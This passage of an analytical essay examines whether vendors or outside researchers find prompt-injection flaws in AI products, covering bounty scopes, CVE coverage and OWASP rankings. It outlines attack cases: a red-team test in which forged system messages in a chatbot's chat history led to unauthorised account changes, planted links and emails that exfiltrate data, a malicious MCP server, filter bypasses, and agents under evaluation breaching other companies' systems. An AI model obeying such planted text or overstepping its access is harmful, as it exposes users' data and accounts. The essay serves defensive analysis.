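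Only three of the cases have exact dates for both the report and the fix. That is too few to compare vendors, especially because what counted as a fix varied. Atlassian stopped links from running prompts, while Salesforce restricted where stolen data could go.

### The flaws nobody publishes

A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone, while a security company usually wants to publish what it finds. The table would therefore look much the same whether outsiders find most flaws first or only a few.

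Suppose a product has 100 flaws. The vendor finds and quietly fixes 80, and outsiders find 15 of the remaining 20, so outsiders found 16% of the 95 known flaws. A second product has 20 flaws. The vendor finds and quietly fixes five, and outsiders find the other 15, or 75%. In both cases the public sees only the 15 flaws that outsiders found.

Bounty payments provide a little evidence about who found an individual flaw first. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offers money for "novel" vulnerabilities. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, from the same month, exclude issues that Google already knows about. Google's payment to Tenable therefore suggests that Google had not found the Cloud Assist flaw itself. The payment does not show how many similar flaws Google had found first. A report that Google rejected as a duplicate would be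 evidence of internal work, but neither Google nor the researcher has much reason to publicise one.

Counts of real attacks have a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year in a row in OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and data on 6,639 incidents made up the other 25%. Few of those incidents involved prompt injection, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach public databases.

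That may be part of the reason, but there are others. Victims may not notice an attack like EchoLeak. People who maintain a database may also file the incident under another heading. For example, if planted text makes an agent delete records, they could file it under "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system too much power to act on its own.

The defence effect is also hard to test, because many recorded incidents would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP treats a small number as compatible with that ranking too. Prompt injection may well deserve first place, but the votes are the main evidence for it.

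### Tests that companies arrange themselves

Some companies do find flaws before outsiders can. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a test of a banking chatbot that had not yet launched. Both work at Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. The attack took several steps:

1. The testers found an exposed interface to the bank's server.
2. Through it, they used SQL injection to take control of the database server.
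3. They intercepted the chat history, which the user's side sent back to the server with each request in a format that was easy to edit.
4. They added fake messages labelled as coming from the system.
5. The model accepted the altered history and let them make unauthorised changes to accounts.

Most of this was ordinary software testing, and the recommended repairs are ordinary too. The server can attach a code to the chat history, calculated with a secret key, so that it can detect any later change. It can also discard system messages that arrive from the user's side.

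Daniels and Muneer do not say who ordered the test, but strangers can rarely reach a chatbot before launch, so the bank or its developer presumably gave permission. The public knows about the flaw only because Mandiant wrote about it, and the bank and product are still unnamed. Mandiant sells this kind of test and probably chose a striking example, so the case can't show how often such tests succeed. It does show that "outsider" covers two groups, the testers a company hires and those who test without being asked.

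Vendors also test their own models or pay others to do it. OpenAI and Reflection published success rates from such tests. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show each flaw, the product it affected and when it was fixed, so readers can't compare them with the table above to work out who found more flaws.

Vendors and outsiders also test different things. The vendors' published rates mostly describe how a model behaves in prepared scenarios, while outsiders often found faults in the finished product, such as those involving Rovo's link parameter and Salesforce's expired domain.

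### What customers can see and may test

Customers usually can't see how a vendor assembles the prompt, but neither could most of the outsiders who found flaws, so this doesn't explain why customers find few. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked when his team wrote the EchoLeak email, and Varonis learned about Rovo's data sources partly by asking Rovo. The hidden prompt slows testing for both groups. Only the vendor has the advantage of seeing it, and the vendor may find most of the flaws without telling anyone.

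With coding agents, customers can often see more. Gemini CLI has a public repository, so its customers could have studied the same code as Meged did.

Contracts might also keep customers from testing, though Google, at least, invited testing under its cloud rules in March 2025. In principle, any Google Cloud product or web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data was meant to be in scope, and a customer could rely on that as easily as a security company. Google handled reports about Google Workspace, its office software, under another programme and excluded some Google-branded sites that other companies host. A company that wanted to test both Cloud Assist and Gemini's access to calendars would therefore have had to check more than one set of rules.

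The published tests also needed little special access. Tenable built a mock victim on Google Cloud, and Zenity used a test Salesforce database. Most large customers could do the same. But these examples are a biased guide to what contracts allow, because a test that a company's lawyers stopped would not be published.

A vendor's permission to test may not cover everything its assistant connects to, either. If Atlassian allowed a test of Rovo, a customer would still need to check the rules for a connected Slack or Google account. This is easiest to settle before signing a contract. Williams, in *AI Security Risks and Vulnerabilities Enterprises Can’t Ignore*, a post for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, recommends reviewing AI suppliers' contracts to see what the suppliers must do after an incident. The customer could ask for a right to test in the same negotiation.

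### Flaws between products and teams

Divided responsibility is a better-supported explanation. Sentry, the customer and the agent's maker could each reasonably think that the others should have stopped the Sentry attack.

The division can also exist within one company. Anthropic controlled its entire Claude Code workflow, and secrets still leaked. Meged told Help Net Security that one part of the software approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he said. He wants the software to check again when it uses a result.

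An attacker starts with a goal, such as stealing a key, and pursues it through every component. Someone who reviews only the approval step has no reason to look at the comments that the workflow posts afterwards. Working from a goal probably gives outsiders an advantage, although a vendor could get it too by telling its own testers to pursue a goal across the whole product.

The idea that internal tests stop at the chat window has less support. OpenAI tests attacks through connectors, and Mandiant's testers directly targeted the server behind the chat. The retailer whose search field had a weaker filter than its chat seems to fit the idea, but this shows only where the retailer put its best filter. It may have tested the search field and misjudged the result.

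### One product, thousands of customers

Each customer of a shared product also has a good reason to leave the search for flaws to someone else. Suppose a flaw takes 20 days of work to find and 5,000 companies use the product. If every company looked for it separately, the search would take 100,000 days of work in total. One security company can find it in 20, and the vendor's repair then protects everyone.

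The publisher of postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP server disguised as an email tool, released 15 clean versions before adding a single line that stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Williams writes that the line forwarded every email the server processed, including password resets and invoices. Any company that used the server could have compared the versions, but it was Idan Dardikman of Koi Security who exposed it.

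Outsiders also find flaws because there are so many of them. If 50 teams examine a popular product and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Each team could still be much worse at finding flaws than the vendor. This assumes the teams work independently, which is only partly true, since Varonis built on earlier work by Tenable and LayerX. Still, frequent outside discoveries are weak evidence that a vendor neglects its own testing.

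None of this helps with an integration that only one company uses. A security firm is unlikely to check whether an appliance name in a washing-machine company's fault log can carry a prompt injection. The finding would interest few readers, and testing for it without permission could be illegal. The company has to find that flaw itself or pay someone to do it.

### Publicity and sales

Nearly all the finders in the table sell security products or services. They give flaws memorable names and present them at conferences, and the bounties look small compared with the value of the attention this brings. Atlassian paid $6,000 for the Rovo link flaw, which would not cover a research team's salaries for long.

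This probably affects which products they test. A flaw in Copilot or Salesforce will interest far more potential buyers than one in a small supplier's assistant, so a lack of published flaws in the small supplier's product is not reassuring.

It can also affect what enters the public record. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the attack needed no user interaction, a claim Noma made and Grafana Labs disputes. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated" and does not mention the dispute.

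Still, commercial motives better explain why companies publish flaws than why vendors missed them. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce would not have changed their products for an invented flaw. Shah, who had no product to sell, tested eight models and several filters.

### What bounty programmes pay for

A bounty programme's scope affects what people report privately. Google told Shah that ways around its filters were out of scope, even though Model Armor had missed all his planted texts.

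Google does pay for the consequences of such attacks. According to SecurityWeek, its reward programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Stealing sensitive data from either kind of product can earn $15,000. So to earn a reward for planted text, a researcher has to show that it causes harm, such as altering someone's records, and not only that it gets past a filter.

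This makes sense because filters miss so many texts that Google could pay for new wordings indefinitely without making anyone safer. A complete attack also shows which part of the product to repair. But customers use Model Armor to catch hostile text, so for them a filter that misses every example is a serious fault in itself. Google may still improve the filter, since its reply concerned rewards. Customers still can't count on bounty hunters to measure how well it works, and would have to test it with their own texts.

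The rule also favours researchers with time and money, because a person who notices a weak filter in an afternoon may need weeks to build an attack that steals data through it.

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him for each way he found around its defences, and says the company treated him well. But he objects that paying for one bypass suggests the matter is closed, even when the same weakness remains and the next bypass is easy to find. He prefers Google's response to the Gemini CLI flaws, which it described as an "Update to the Trust Model", because with that name Google acknowledged a problem with the design.

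The name matters less than Google's change, which stopped automated workflows from trusting a folder's settings by default. Paying per bypass also had benefits at Anthropic, because it rewarded Meged for coming back, and his second and third reports revealed leaks that the first patch had missed. A vendor could keep those benefits and meet his objection by reviewing the whole design whenever someone gets past the same defence twice, or by paying extra for a report that identifies the common cause.

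Some programmes are struggling with the number of reports. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026), a press release from a security vendor, says that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty paused submissions because of AI-assisted research. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, turned applicants away for the first time. If more programmes close or slow down, researchers may publish sooner because they have nobody to report to.

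### Flaws without a CVE identifier

Many security teams learn about flaws through CVE identifiers. Their software compares the products they run with a public list and raises an alert when one matches. This works poorly for AI integrations because similar flaws do not always receive an identifier.

| Flaw | CVE identifier | How the vendor delivered the fix |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | On its own servers |
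| Links in Rovo | None as of 8 August 2026 | On its own servers |
| Claude Code's GitHub workflow | CVE-2026-54316 | In the product's software |
| Access token in Claude Desktop | None, according to Tenet | In the product's software |

EchoLeak has a vulnerability identifier even though Microsoft's customers had nothing to install, but the flaw in Claude Desktop, which runs on the customer's computer, has none. A customer might expect the reverse, with identifiers given only to flaws in software that they have to update.

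Four cases are too few for a general rate, and OWASP's three roundups of AI security incidents in 2026 cannot provide one either. OWASP describes the first as not exhaustive and the second as six selected cases. The third gives CVE references "where available". The first two also overlap from 1 to 11 April, so adding them together could count an incident twice.

Many of the incidents in these roundups would not qualify for a CVE identifier, because a CVE describes a flaw in a particular product. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that a major case in the first roundup was a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to help them. The attackers were misusing working products. SC Media reports that the third roundup highlights two incidents in which AI agents under evaluation got into other companies' systems,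 and two self-spreading programs that infected software packages. A low share of CVEs among such cases would be weak evidence of how vendors treat prompt injection.

Coding agents have a fuller public record. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects found 57 security advisories for the workflow tool n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. These advisories cover many kinds of flaw, and teams that use the tools can read them. A high count may also mean that a project's developers disclose flaws openly, so n8n is not necessarily less safe than a product with no advisories.

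Even a vulnerability with an identifier may now come with less information. Beazley Security reports that the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 36% in the second, or about 61% over the two quarters. NIST no longer adds details such as severity to every new entry on the list. An alert could therefore arrive late or without a severity score.

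A team that relies on CVEs also needs other sources for its hosted assistants, including the vendor's advisories and release notes and posts by security companies. No single source is enough. Salesforce's advisories page, for example, had a gap after ForcedLeak.

A published flaw in one product is also a reason to test similar ones. Varonis described Reprompt in January 2026, when a link could still run a prompt in Atlassian's Rovo. A customer who read about it and tried a harmless canary in a Rovo link could have found the same weakness almost six months before Atlassian fixed it.
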